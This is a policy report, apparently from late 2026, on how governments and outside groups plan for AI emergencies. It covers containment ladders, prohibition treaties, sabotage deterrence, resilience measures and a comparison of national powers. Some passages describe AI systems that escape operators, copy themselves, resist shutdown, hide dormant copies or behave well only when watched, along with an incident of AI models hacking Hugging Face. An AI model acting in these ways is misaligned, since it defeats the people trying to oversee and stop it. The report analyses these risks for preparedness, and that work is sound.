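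Grundy and Sadler want the government to list AI as a separate hazard. They point out that the framework defines a cyber incident as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon causes none of these, and neither does a model that escapes its operator and copies itself. If officials used the cyber plan anyway, they might call in the wrong people. AI developers and data centre operators have few links with Australia's emergency planners and would be meeting them for the first time during a crisis.

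One argument against a separate category is that AI can contribute to almost any emergency. If someone released a pathogen designed with AI, Australia's health department would need to lead the response, and a second minister responsible for "AI incidents" could cause confusion. Grundy and Sadler's argument is strongest for loss of control, which does not clearly belong to any existing department. For other emergencies, a supporting plan might be enough if it listed the contacts at AI companies, the technical options and who may authorise them. Ministers could start on the contact list now, whichever approach they choose.

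### Stopping it

Even with a shutdown order, officials would depend on engineers at the developer, the cloud company and the victim's IT department to shut down the AI system. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that the right method depends on whether the system is working against the people trying to stop it.

In some emergencies, automatic circuit breakers may be enough. For example, several trading agents might react to each other so fast that they drain a bank's cash before anyone can intervene, and disconnecting them would end the problem. American stock exchanges already use a similar measure, pausing trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7% in a day.

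Circuit breakers need careful settings. If 1,000 hospitals each install one that mistakenly cuts off their AI agents one day in a thousand, then on average one hospital a day will lose its agents. Staff would soon be tempted to disable the breakers. A breaker that stops only the riskiest actions, such as deleting records, would cause less disruption, so staff might leave it on.

A system that resists is harder to contain, because it may change its behaviour in response to each measure. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response, each more drastic than the last. In the first, responders monitor the system more closely and isolate the affected machines. In the second, they shut down parts of the network and deny the system computing power. In the third, they cut electricity and industrial production, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. They must also remove the threat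 before they restore anything, since dormant copies of the system could restart when the power returns.

The ladder spells out a decision that politicians would otherwise face unprepared, but nobody has tested its upper rungs. Switching off a national power grid could kill many people, so an official would have to be extremely confident in the diagnosis. Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of the framework, though officials would need both to justify escalating. In the first hours, responders might not even know whether they were dealing with a resistant system, a faulty one or a human attacker.

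Speed matters for less drastic measures too. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be sufficient, and that containment could fail if a system gains substantial resources before anyone notices. Containing an agent that runs on servers in several countries would also require foreign help. Chatham House has suggested that a UN technology office write protocols for cross-border incidents in advance, which would be quicker than negotiating a treaty.

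### Keeping services running

Containment causes some of the damage, so a country that copes well with disconnection can act earlier. Gruetzemacher argues for investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power because leaders are more likely to order a necessary shutdown if they expect the harm to be manageable. This adds to the usual argument for such spending, that it helps in many kinds of disaster.

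The simplest fallback is to work by hand. A hospital can print patient lists and drug doses at the start of each shift, keep paper forms on the wards and give staff radios in case the phones fail. But this is slower. Suppose an emergency department can treat 20 patients an hour with computers but only 12 on paper. If 18 arrive each hour, the queue grows by six an hour when the computers are down, or 144 in a day. The hospital therefore has to decide beforehand which routine work it will cancel and where it will send patients it can't treat, and it has to practise working by hand.

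A backup supplier helps if it doesn't share the main supplier's weakness. A hospital might pay for two AI models from different companies and then find that both run in the same data centre. The backup might also be overloaded if every other customer of the failed model switched to it at once. Contracts that guarantee capacity in an emergency cost more, and a small hospital may reasonably decide to spend the money on paper-based procedures instead.

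The public needs to know what is happening. British officials used the emergency alert system for mobile phones five times between 2023 and July 2025, including to support evacuations during floods, according to the UK Government. The system depends on working phone networks, which an AI-enabled attack might disable. China's plan calls for officials to bang gongs, blow whistles and knock on doors to reach people whom electronic warnings may miss. Chinese authorities must normally hold a first press conference within 24 hours of a serious emergency.

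People would also have to distinguish official warnings from fake ones. Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that researchers at CETaS want ministers to prepare for people using AI to spread falsehoods and incite violence after a terrorist attack or similar crisis. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, told Matthews that scammers would call customers during a banking outage, pretending to be from the bank. Governments could reduce the danger by telling people now which channels they will use and what they will never ask for.

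Households can reduce the demand on emergency services by storing supplies. Federal guidance in the United States recommends keeping food, water, medication, cash, backup power and copies of important documents. British ministers suggest basics such as bottled water and a torch, partly because the authorities may not reach everyone in the first hours or days of a widespread power cut. China's plan also encourages people to store supplies. These supplies would not stop an AI system, but a family with cash and a week's medicine can wait while the pharmacy's computers are down. Poorer families may not be able to afford them, and patients who need electrical equipment at home need more than basic supplies, so local officials still have to know where they live.

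### Recovery

Technicians would begin restoring a hospital's computers after an AI attack much as they would after any other hack, with clean backups, new passwords and a check of each machine. They would also have to decide when it was safe to reconnect the AI. If the developer doesn't know why an agent misbehaved, an updated version could do it again. Technicians could restore the least risky functions first, such as summarising records, and prevent the agent from changing anything until it had behaved well for some time. Good behaviour would be weaker evidence of safety if the agent could tell that people were watching it.

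Somebody also has to declare the emergency over. In China, the body that started the response ends it. Elsewhere, the decision could be awkward, because the developer would want to resume serving customers while officials might prefer to wait. A regulator with no model testers of its own would find it hard to disagree with the company.

After the worst emergencies in China, the central government or a department it authorises must establish the cause, publish the findings and use them to decide who is responsible and who gets compensation. Zhang and colleagues recommend that AI developers also hold "blameless" reviews, which look for what went wrong without punishing anyone, so that the people closest to the incident speak freely. Assigning responsibility conflicts with encouraging people to speak freely, because an engineer who expects to lose their job or go to prison has good reason to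 keep quiet about a mistake.

Civil aviation separates safety investigators from prosecutors. China, the United States, Britain and Australia don't appear to have an independent investigator for AI accidents, so the companies involved would control much of the evidence. They would also learn whether their rivals' systems had the same weakness only if the findings were shared.

### What AI companies are planning for

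AI developers would do much of the detection and containment, so their own emergency plans matter. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Curi in October that they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

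The planning that Curi describes is mostly political. Executives expect the public and Congress to turn against the industry, and they want to influence the laws that would follow, so they are concentrating on educating members of Congress. This is ordinary behaviour for an industry that fears regulation, but it would not help a hospital on the day of the attack.

OpenAI told Curi that its teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and don't treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Companies may well have better technical plans that they keep private, since publishing every detail could help an attacker. But they could safely disclose how often they practise, whether officials and hospitals take part, and how long they take to find and stop a rogue agent. Without this information, a government can't sensibly rely on the companies in its own plan.

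## What plans have groups outside government proposed?

Groups outside government have published plans that go well beyond current law, and they disagree about what to do first. Some want to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Others expect great powers to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. Still others want countries to get better at withstanding damage, or want governments to have the staff and legal powers to set safety rules. No government has banned superintelligence or publicly endorsed a policy of sabotage.

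| Approach | Greatest fear | Early steps | Who must act | Likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | People permanently lose control to a superintelligence | Ban large training runs and some research; track AI chips | The United States and China, then nearly every country | A secret project, or methods that need few chips |
| Deterrence | A rival gains total dominance or loses control of its AI | Watch rival projects, issue warnings, then sabotage them in growing steps | Great powers and their intelligence services | Governments misread the evidence and start a war |
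| Resilience | Frequent accidents and misuse that spread between organisations | Limit what AI agents can reach; keep manual fallbacks | Everyone from households to national governments | A disaster too large or fast for recovery |
| State capacity and binding standards | Officials don't understand a dangerous model or can't act on it | Fund government testers; set mandatory rules; rehearse | Legislators and national agencies | Agencies lack money, staff or independence |

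### Prohibition

The campaign group ControlAI sets out three phases in *A Narrow Path*. In the first, Safety, countries pass laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, international institutions keep rivalry or a rogue developer from undoing those measures. People wait until the third phase, Flourishing, to build powerful AI that they can control. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes the campaign to put this plan into effect. Citizens and organisations lobby lawmakers, officials and journalists in their own countries, some countries legislate first, and pressure builds for a treaty.

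A country that paused AI development alone would gain little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States did so, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft treaty therefore starts with the United States and China.

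The United States and China would run an executive council and bring in nearly all other countries, using sanctions if necessary. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra safety duties and a hundredth of California's. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

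Neither government would trust the other's word, so much of the draft is about checking compliance. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, power consumption, whistleblowers and surprise inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. They would need physical access at first, because tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips is still in development.

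Sixteen chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take almost five years to perform 10^24 operations. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. After three years of such progress, the same 16 chips could train a model as capable as a current 10^24-operation model in about 67 days. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI models more capable. Its drafters dislike this ban but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for officials to interview.

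Interviews would be less useful once AI systems do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that countries had to stop before anyone trained a model able to automate much of AI development. After that, inspectors would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more invasive. If the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute are right about how close recursive self-improvement is, the draft will soon need rewriting.

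Members would answer a violation with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the offending project. The halt might last decades, until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues admit that the halt would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and give governments surveillance powers that they could abuse. They think leaving superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a greater threat to freedom.

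The treaty could fail if a country stayed outside it or a member cheated in secret. A leader who suspected a hidden project would have to choose between trusting the inspectors and joining a race. The drafters also concede that the political will for the treaty doesn't exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as support grows, much as countries have done in arms control.

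### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predict that any great power will sabotage a rival's AI project before it can give the rival total dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear balance in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

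A rival that built a superintelligence and kept control of it might develop weapons that defeated everyone else's, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If the rival lost control, other countries would suffer too. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think both dangers would most plausibly come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement.

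Governments would watch each other's AI projects, state which developments they would not tolerate, and respond to violations in steps. They might first covertly sabotage a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally strike data centres or power supplies. Each step would give the rival a chance to stop. Meanwhile, the governments would negotiate inspections that could gradually supplement spying. The strategy also involves controlling the spread of advanced chips and staying competitive in AI.

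Whether this will happen and whether governments should encourage it are separate questions, as Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, points out. He takes China as the country threatening sabotage and estimates three probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70%.
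- China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months: about 60%.
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war: about 60%.

Multiplying them gives about 25%. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and the result would be 15% if each were ten points lower and 39% if each were ten points higher.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a clear red line that the other side can monitor and nobody can get around. AI research becomes automated gradually, so a country could advance in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrasts this with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government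 could miss a real breakthrough or mistake ordinary work for one. Inspections would help, but MIRI considers this argument circular, because the threat of attack is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, and governments need inspections to target that threat properly.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice. They also argue that a vague line can deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. The example only partly supports them, because everybody would notice if the power grid went down, but a recursion could look from outside like any other busy data centre.

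Sabotage may also be too weak. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have hit, according to MIRI. After an attack, AI developers can return to an earlier saved copy of a model. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that a campaign of physical attacks would have to reach hundreds of sites, which neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a country that gives up its project under threat loses the same thing as one whose project is attacked, so it may as well carry on.

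Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself. A determined rival would have to spend time and money protecting its data centres, which are too large and hot to bury easily, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. By then, though, the remaining options might be close to war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think the race itself causes that tension and that warnings and agreed steps would reduce it. They are right that spying and sabotage would be tempting even without a doctrine. But they also expect countries to become more accepting of such attacks, which could make a mistaken one more likely.

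When AI models hacked Hugging Face in July, the company could not at first tell whose models they were. A government that found an AI agent wrecking its best training run might similarly mistake a runaway agent for a rival's attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without attribution, but a government that retaliated against the wrong country could start a war by accident.

MAIM also conflicts with efforts to secure AI companies. It works best if rivals can still break into each other's projects, and its proponents advise against security measures that would look like a drastic escalation. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025), instead wanted American developers to be able to reach the highest level of protection against foreign states within one to three months of deciding to do so. *Against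 racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that if developers reached that level, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles. Without that protection, criminals might find it easier to steal a model.

Mazarr would replace the threats with a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. They would keep watching each other, try not to fall far behind, and protect their AI systems and the rest of society so that an attack would gain little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a similar proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They draw on how the nuclear rivalry became more stable during the Cold War, reasoning that a country that can survive an attack has less reason to strike first.

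### Resilience

People who doubt that superintelligence is coming soon also mainly recommend resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restricting powerful models to a few trusted organisations. They think governments could not enforce such limits for long, and that relying on a few suppliers would make the world fragile, since one flaw or bad decision could affect everybody. They would put most defences further from the model, such as in email filters, which can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

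RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes the most detailed case for resilience in a national AI strategy. It builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that some failures in a complicated system whose parts affect each other quickly will combine in ways nobody foresaw, however good the safety devices. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents common. He sets aside human extinction and limitless abundance and focuses on the many possible futures in between, where the damage reduces or even outweighs AI's benefits.

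Jackson addresses governments that mainly want to win a race. He argues that a country that gets advanced AI later but suffers less damage could eventually overtake the leader, and gives the example of a latecomer whose costs are 5% lower. How long this takes depends heavily on the size of the costs. Suppose AI benefits each country by $100 billion a year and accidents cost the leader $90 billion. The leader keeps $10 billion and the latecomer $14.5 billion, so the latecomer would make up a five-year head start in about 11 years. If accidents cost the leader only $20 billion, catching up would take 400 years. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less for competition when AI does little damage.

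Most of his recommendations are for organisations and people who use AI. A household that lets an agent manage its money would keep some of it in an account the agent can't access. A company would cap the number of orders an agent can place in an hour. Power and telephone companies would keep the ability to work without AI, and data centre operators would learn to cut off one customer's faulty system without disconnecting a hospital whose systems are in the same building. City officials would find out beforehand whether they are allowed to cut the power to a data centre. National governments would clarify liability, support insurance and help workers who lose their jobs to AI, partly to prevent unrest.

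These measures are useful even before anyone knows who or what caused an incident, but a careful company remains exposed to careless ones. Each company may put off spending because it expects the others to do nothing. Researchers noticed the same problem when American companies were deciding how to protect themselves after the attacks of 11 September 2001. To avoid it, companies could agree to act together, or government could lead.

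### State capacity and binding standards

Another group of plans would improve government itself. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, worries about AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological weapons and malfunctions. It also worries that the reaction to a disaster could hold back American AI, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power.

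CNAS wants the US government to be able to spot dangers early, change policy quickly and contain incidents. Under its plan, Congress would fund the Commerce Department's testing centre properly, and the centre would lead the government's work on AI risks. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would prepare options for particular emergencies. Officials would rehearse with AI companies, review what went wrong after each incident, and discuss emergency methods even with adversaries.

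CNAS is cautious about regulation. It would keep information-sharing voluntary at first but have officials prepare a plan for mandatory sharing and testing in case companies stopped cooperating. This avoids writing detailed rules for dangers that may not appear. However, someone would still have to decide that voluntary cooperation had failed, and the companies would probably disagree.

Ten months later, on 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 19 other organisations and five individuals wrote to the US Senate that voluntary measures were not enough. Their letter followed the summer's incidents with AI agents and several accounts by whistleblowers. The signatories asked for safety standards set and enforced by the government, and for mandatory independent evaluation of models, including those that companies use only internally. They also wanted states to remain free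 to pass stricter laws. The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies. The Future of Life Institute and MIRI's Malo Bourgon also signed, so some supporters of prohibition will back much milder rules in the meantime.

The letter does not say what the standards should contain or which agency should write them, a large omission given how weak the federal testing centre is. An agency without experts might copy the companies' own standards into regulations, while one with experts but no powers could only advise. The proposals in the letter and the CNAS report therefore depend on each other more than their different tones suggest.

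Campaigners in smaller countries have a different problem, because their governments have authority over few of the leading developers. AI Governance and Safety Canada has drawn up a plan for Canada. In Australia, most respondents to an expert survey rated official measures inadequate, and the charity Good Ancestors wants the government to plan for AI emergencies as a separate hazard. Neither country could stop a dangerous training run in California or Shanghai, so domestic limits on training would protect it less than emergency planning and diplomacy.

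### How fast will AI advance?

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Supporters of prohibition and deterrence take seriously the possibility of a leap from automated research to superintelligence within months or a few years. If that happened, a resilience programme that takes ten years would come too late, and a country that fell behind might panic. Mazarr expects many small steps instead, with progress much faster in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to check discoveries, and factories to make things. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to take decades to absorb the technology.

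The British measurements of hacking ability support the faster view of what models can do. They are weaker evidence of how soon AI could transform an army or an economy, which a country would need for dominance. Mazarr also expected a series of serious but limited threats to begin soon, and the incidents of 2026 fit his description. A leap is still possible, since small incidents could come before one.

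### Can anyone contain a dangerous system?

The dispute between putting prevention first and putting resilience first depends largely on whether defence can keep up with attack. Scher and colleagues think some attacks, possibly including biological ones, will remain much easier than defence. Even where defenders could win eventually, attackers might have better tools for a time. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that drastic restrictions would do great harm if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, partly by concentrating power and weakening the defences people need.

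In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) argues that once one developer has demonstrated an ability, others can usually reproduce it for less as hardware, methods and knowledge improve, so a growing number of people have a reason to acquire it. If a $100 million model became three times cheaper to reproduce each year, it would cost about $1.2 million after four years. Limits on training could give hospitals and vaccine makers several years to prepare, but they would not keep the ability scarce permanently unless governments also stopped the research that makes it cheaper.

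Governments can do much without settling the argument. A hospital's offline backups don't interfere with a treaty, and Jackson says he is not arguing against prevention. The camps do conflict over open-weight models, which more defenders can use and study but nobody can withdraw once released. The case for keeping a model private is strong if it might help someone make a pathogen, even if extinction is very unlikely, but Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument when a model mostly helps technicians repair software.

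### Will rivals cooperate?

MIRI's researchers believe that American and Chinese leaders would accept a halt if they understood the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals will negotiate seriously only when each can damage the other's projects. Mazarr hopes that one side's restraint will encourage the other's, though he admits there is too little trust to rely on promises alone.

There is little evidence for any of this. A limit on training would require inspections and real sacrifice, and the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons required neither. Better ways to check what chips are being used for would help under all three approaches, and Delaney recommends research on them whether or not one favours MAIM.

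### What have governments taken up?

Proposals to prohibit superintelligence have had the least success. Even the British shutdown amendment that ControlAI published is only a proposal, and it would create an emergency power, which is much narrower than a ban. As for MAIM, Mazarr saw no sign that American or Chinese officials expected a sudden, decisive AI advantage that would justify attacks. Secret plans may exist, but they can't deter a country that doesn't know about them.

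Jackson found measures for managing AI risk in the American AI Action Plan, China's latest five-year plan and the EU's approach. China's policy on spreading AI through its economy also includes early warning and emergency response. None of these policies presents resilience as a way to gain on competitors, as Jackson would like them to.

The American response to CNAS has been mixed. Executive Order 14409 provided for government tests of frontier models, but gave the deciding role to the National Security Agency rather than the testing centre that CNAS favoured. More of the ARI coalition's requests have been taken up, at least on paper. Thirteen days after its letter, AI companies promised the White House that they would use outside auditors, but the promise has no legal force. The draft SAFE AI Act would set binding federal standards and let states go further, as the coalition asked. This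 overlap doesn't prove that the letter influenced the bill, because members of Congress had been working on frontier AI bills since at least July.

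## How do countries' plans differ, and why?

Only the European Union combines a list of banned AI practices, binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and the power to take such a model off the market. China's rules are also binding, but they mostly cover what public AI services may produce. Most other governments rely on voluntary guidance, general laws, and emergency plans written for other disasters. The table leaves out criminal and election laws, which ban some AI fakes in several countries.

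| | Outright bans | Duties on developers | Shutdown power | AI named in an emergency plan | Coordinating body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None federally; Texas bans some uses (law) | Voluntary federally (policy); binding in California and, from 2027, New York (law) | Export controls (law); several shutdown bills (proposal) | None known; cyber plan would apply (policy) | White House offices and the Commerce Department (policy) |
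| Britain | None | Voluntary testing (policy) | General emergency powers (law); AI shutdown clause (proposal) | Response capability for AI agents under way (policy) | Cabinet committee under the prime minister (policy) |
| European Union | Ten practices (law) | Binding (law) | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (law) | None known | AI Office and AI Board (law) |
| China | Some AI-generated content (law) | Assessment and filing before launch (law) | Suspend a public service (law) | One mention in the national plan; guidelines for AI services (policy) | Cyberspace Administration, under Party leaders (policy) |
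| Australia | None | Voluntary guidance (policy) | Orders to critical infrastructure (law) | AI incidents go through the general crisis framework (policy) | Industry and Home Affairs departments (policy) |
| Canada | None | Voluntary code (policy) | General emergency powers (law) | None known | AI minister (policy) |
| Japan | None | Duty to cooperate, without fines (law) | None specific to AI | None known | AI Strategic Headquarters under the prime minister (law) |
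| South Korea | None | Binding for the largest models (law) | Order a company to stop a violation (law) | None known | National AI Strategy Committee under the president (law) |
| India | None | Voluntary guidelines (policy) | Block online services (law) | None known | IT ministry; a cross-government group (proposal) |
| Singapore | None | Voluntary frameworks (policy) | Orders against cyber threats (law) | None known | National AI Council under the prime minister (policy) |

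A country can have useful powers without an AI law. During a serious incident, Australian ministers can authorise an order to a critical infrastructure company, such as the operator of a large data centre. In Singapore, the minister can order anyone to take measures against a cyber threat to essential services. Legislators wrote both security laws with human attackers in mind, but these powers could also work against an AI agent on a local server.

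### Who coordinates in Washington

The White House writes American AI policy, but the Commerce Department holds many of the legal powers, including export controls, and runs the federal testing centre. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) describes the department and the White House science office as rivals for influence. One unnamed source described the science office's staff as "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the story fake news.

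Even if everyone cooperates, several channels in the system could reach different conclusions about the same model. In June, Commerce restricted two Anthropic models through export controls. The same month, government concerns forced OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Models that are good at hacking can also go through a voluntary review. Sam Altman told Axios (2026) in September that the administration had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model this way.

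The president can settle disputes between these offices, but that makes the outcome hard for companies and allies to predict. In September officials were still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, opposed any new regulator. The states enforce their own AI laws and run much of the emergency response.

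### Britain's new machinery

Andy Burnham moved AI policy to the centre of government in his first week as prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced an AI Taskforce on 24 July. Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads the taskforce and attends cabinet.

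The Taskforce's remit is to transform public services and promote growth, and the announcement does not mention preparing for disasters. But the government put AISI under the same central office, and in September it also appointed Jade Leung as the Taskforce's security adviser. She was stepping back from her full-time job as the prime minister's AI adviser, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promised a successor "in due course".

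On 30 November, Burnham announced a Cabinet Committee on AI, which he will chair. Cabinet committees can make decisions that bind the whole government. This one could, for example, settle a dispute between a health minister who wants AI agents on hospital wards and security officials who want them kept off the network. The Prime Minister's Office asked it to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks.

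Critics doubt that British ministers know what they want. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms. It reports that Narayan told an audience at Labour's conference that Britain had already "effectively banned superintelligence", because it lacked the power and data centres to build one and copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought this overstated the law. Copyright owners may sue a developer that trains on unlicensed material, but that does not amount to a ban on training. British copyright law would also do little about a model trained in California.

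Less than two weeks later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". By December the government was putting an international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham's priorities have changed too. Before Burnham took office, Manthorpe's *Andy Burnham's AI Question* reported that he did not see AI as a priority in itself. He has since admitted that he needed persuading to give AI a seat in cabinet, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting.

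Changing course after a summer of incidents is reasonable, and the government has partly funded the change. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement does not include a breakdown by purpose, which would show the government's real priorities.

### Brussels and Beijing

The EU spreads responsibility more widely, mostly by law. A European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, helps the AI Office and the national authorities apply the rules consistently.

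If AI agents attacked hospitals in Lyon and Milan, French and Italian officials would run the response and share information through EU-CyCLONe, a network of national cyber crisis authorities. In a major crisis, the country holding the presidency of the EU's Council could call the member governments together. The AI Office could tell the model's developer to restrict it in Europe, but it could not give orders to an ambulance service. This division protects national control over policing and health, but it also means that the officials who understand the model and those who run the response work under separate laws and may hardly know each other.

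In China, the Communist Party sets the direction of AI policy. President Xi Jinping heads the party's commission on cyberspace, whose office is also the Cyberspace Administration, the main regulator of public AI services. Other ministries handle industry, science and policing, and agencies often issue rules together, as seven did with the 2023 rules on generative AI. In April 2025, Xi told the party's leaders that China needed systems for early warning and emergency response to AI risks.

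This structure lets leaders settle disputes between ministries faster than the EU's does. But central leaders still depend on what provincial officials and companies tell them, and people may hesitate to report a failure to someone who can end their career. The Cyberspace Administration's experience is mainly with online content and data. Handling an AI agent that resisted shutdown would require different skills, and public documents do not make clear who would supply them.

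### The smaller AI powers

Australia addresses severe risks the most explicitly of the five countries below, at least in its main strategy. In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government warned that AI would probably worsen existing security threats and "create new and unknown threats". It made the Department of Home Affairs and the police responsible for reducing the most serious risks, and committed A$29.9 million to an AI safety institute, according to The Nightly's *Government plan raises fears AI will exacerbate national security challenges*. Ministers had proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI in 2024, but the plan relies mainly on existing laws, so it doesn't require developers to help prevent the incidents that the government promises to prepare for.

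Canada started early, with a 2017 strategy that paid for research and training and covered the ethics of AI but not emergencies. Since 2023, developers have been able to sign a voluntary code. In November 2024 the government opened an AI safety institute with C$50 million over five years. A bill to regulate high-impact AI systems died in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. In October 2025 ministers consulted the public on a new strategy, with safety as one of several themes. None of these measures lets officials stop a dangerous model.

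Japan has an AI law with hardly any penalties. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 put the prime minister in charge of an AI Strategic Headquarters that includes the whole cabinet. Companies must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance. Legislators mentioned crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as dangers of misuse, but not mass casualties or loss of control. The law mainly aims to get more people to develop and use AI. Because the cabinet already meets about AI, it could make decisions quickly in a crisis, but it would need legal powers from other laws.

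India comes closer to naming the worst cases. In guidelines published in November 2025, its IT ministry listed loss of control and threats to national security among the risks of AI. It recommended a national database of AI incidents and a group to coordinate ministries and regulators. But it saw no need for a separate AI law yet, and set no threshold at which a harmful incident becomes a national emergency. India's states are responsible for police and public health, so the group would also need arrangements with each state.

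Singapore's 2023 strategy is mostly about using AI well, with safety as part of earning public trust. A more practical, voluntary framework from January 2026 advises organisations to limit what an AI agent can access, decide when a person must approve its actions, and test it before and after launch. In February, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced that he would chair a National AI Council, mainly to promote AI in industries such as finance and healthcare. Singapore's approach could prevent many accidents in local offices and hospitals, but it does not address the training of frontier models, which happens elsewhere.

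### Why do the plans differ?

Only some of the differences fit the popular explanation that governments go easy on AI developers that bring them jobs and tax revenue. It fits the United States and the EU well. The US government mostly asks its developers to volunteer for testing, while the EU, which has few frontier developers, imposes duties on developers from any country. California is an exception, because it regulates AI developers even though several of the leading companies are based there. Japan has little frontier industry to protect, yet its law has no fines. It hopes to attract AI companies, which can make a government as cautious about regulating them as already having them.

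Legal tradition explains the form of countries' AI rules better than their strictness. The EU's AI Act borrows from its product safety laws, under which manufacturers must meet requirements before they sell a machine or a toy. Britain has preferred to leave AI to the existing regulators of medicine, finance and other fields. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) places Britain between the EU and the United States, less cautious than the EU but more willing to address risks than the United States. Legal tradition doesn't easily explain the difference between Japan and South Korea. Both have civil-law systems with strong ministries and passed AI laws within about five months of each other, but South Korea chose a compute threshold and fines while Japan chose neither.

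Rivalry between the United States and China helps explain why neither limits how capable a model may be. Each fears that the other would use a pause to catch up or pull ahead. China also makes companies file their chatbots with a regulator, which slows its own industry. Political control explains this better than rivalry does. Rivalry can also produce restrictions, such as American export controls on chips and models.

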